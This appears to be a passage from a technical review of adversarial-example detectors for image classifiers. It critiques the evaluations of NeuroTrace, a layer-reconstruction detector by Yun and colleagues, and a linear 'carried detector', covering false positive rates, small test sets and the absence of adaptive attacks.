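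These scores may be too favourable. Wu and colleagues describe training the detector on an image's adversarial features minus its clean features. An operator has only the incoming image and couldn't do that subtraction, and it isn't clear how far the reported results depend on it. They also say that the method withstands adaptive attacks, but their evaluation includes none. They acknowledge that the method transfers poorly between models, which is the problem the linear map is meant to solve.

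In **NeuroTrace**, Ben Hmida and Khan represent each pass through the network as a graph. The nodes summarise the activations of individual channels or neurons, and the edges carry the weights that connect them. A graph neural network then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial. On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% to 99% of attacked images at a 1% false positive rate when trained and tested on the same attack. Each test had only 200 clean images, so a 1% rate is two false alarms. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255.

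The detector also reached 96.67% to 100% accuracy when trained on gradient-based attacks and tested on gradient-free ones, or the reverse. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 30 clean and 30 attacked images. Even with no false alarms among 30 clean images, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. Ben Hmida and Khan say they did not test adaptive attacks. They measured 16 to 21 seconds to extract each ResNet-20 graph and recommend the method for offline analysis, whereas the carried detector needs one dot product.

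**Layer inconsistency.** Yun and colleagues train small networks on clean images to reconstruct a classifier's intermediate layers from its final embedding. An attack often disturbs a few layers much more than the rest, so their score rises when the errors are both large and concentrated:

score = (log n − H) · log ē

Here n is the number of reconstructed layers, ē is the average error, and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, which is highest when they are all equal. Four errors of 1 give a score of 0, and raising one of them to 6 gives a score of about 1.03. A second score measures how much slight, learned alterations to the image change the classifier's output, relative to how much they change its internal features. The final detector combines both scores.

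Yun and colleagues tested the combined detector against adaptive attacks, which target both the classifier and the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. With a pixel limit of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, adaptive attacks cut the system's robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4%, while a query-based attack that ignored the detector left it at 97.6%. The carried detector's published results all come from attacks that ignore the detector, which are easier to withstand.

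Adding the detector to a robustly trained classifier kept robust accuracy above 93% under the same adaptive attack, but this means the original classifier can no longer be left unchanged. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain to be tried.

They also measured whether fooling the classifier conflicts with avoiding the detector. For their layer-reconstruction score, the two goals required pixel changes in opposing directions on 99.8% of the images tested, with a median cosine of −0.76. A builder can roughly check for this conflict in the carried detector without running an attack. Changing the label from y to y′ means moving the embedding along c(y′) − c(y), the difference between two rows of the classification matrix, while the detector responds to movement along Mᵀw. If the cosine between these vectors is close to zero for most pairs of categories, moving the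 embedding can change its label without triggering the detector. Unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so a builder should expect little conflict unless the measurement shows otherwise.
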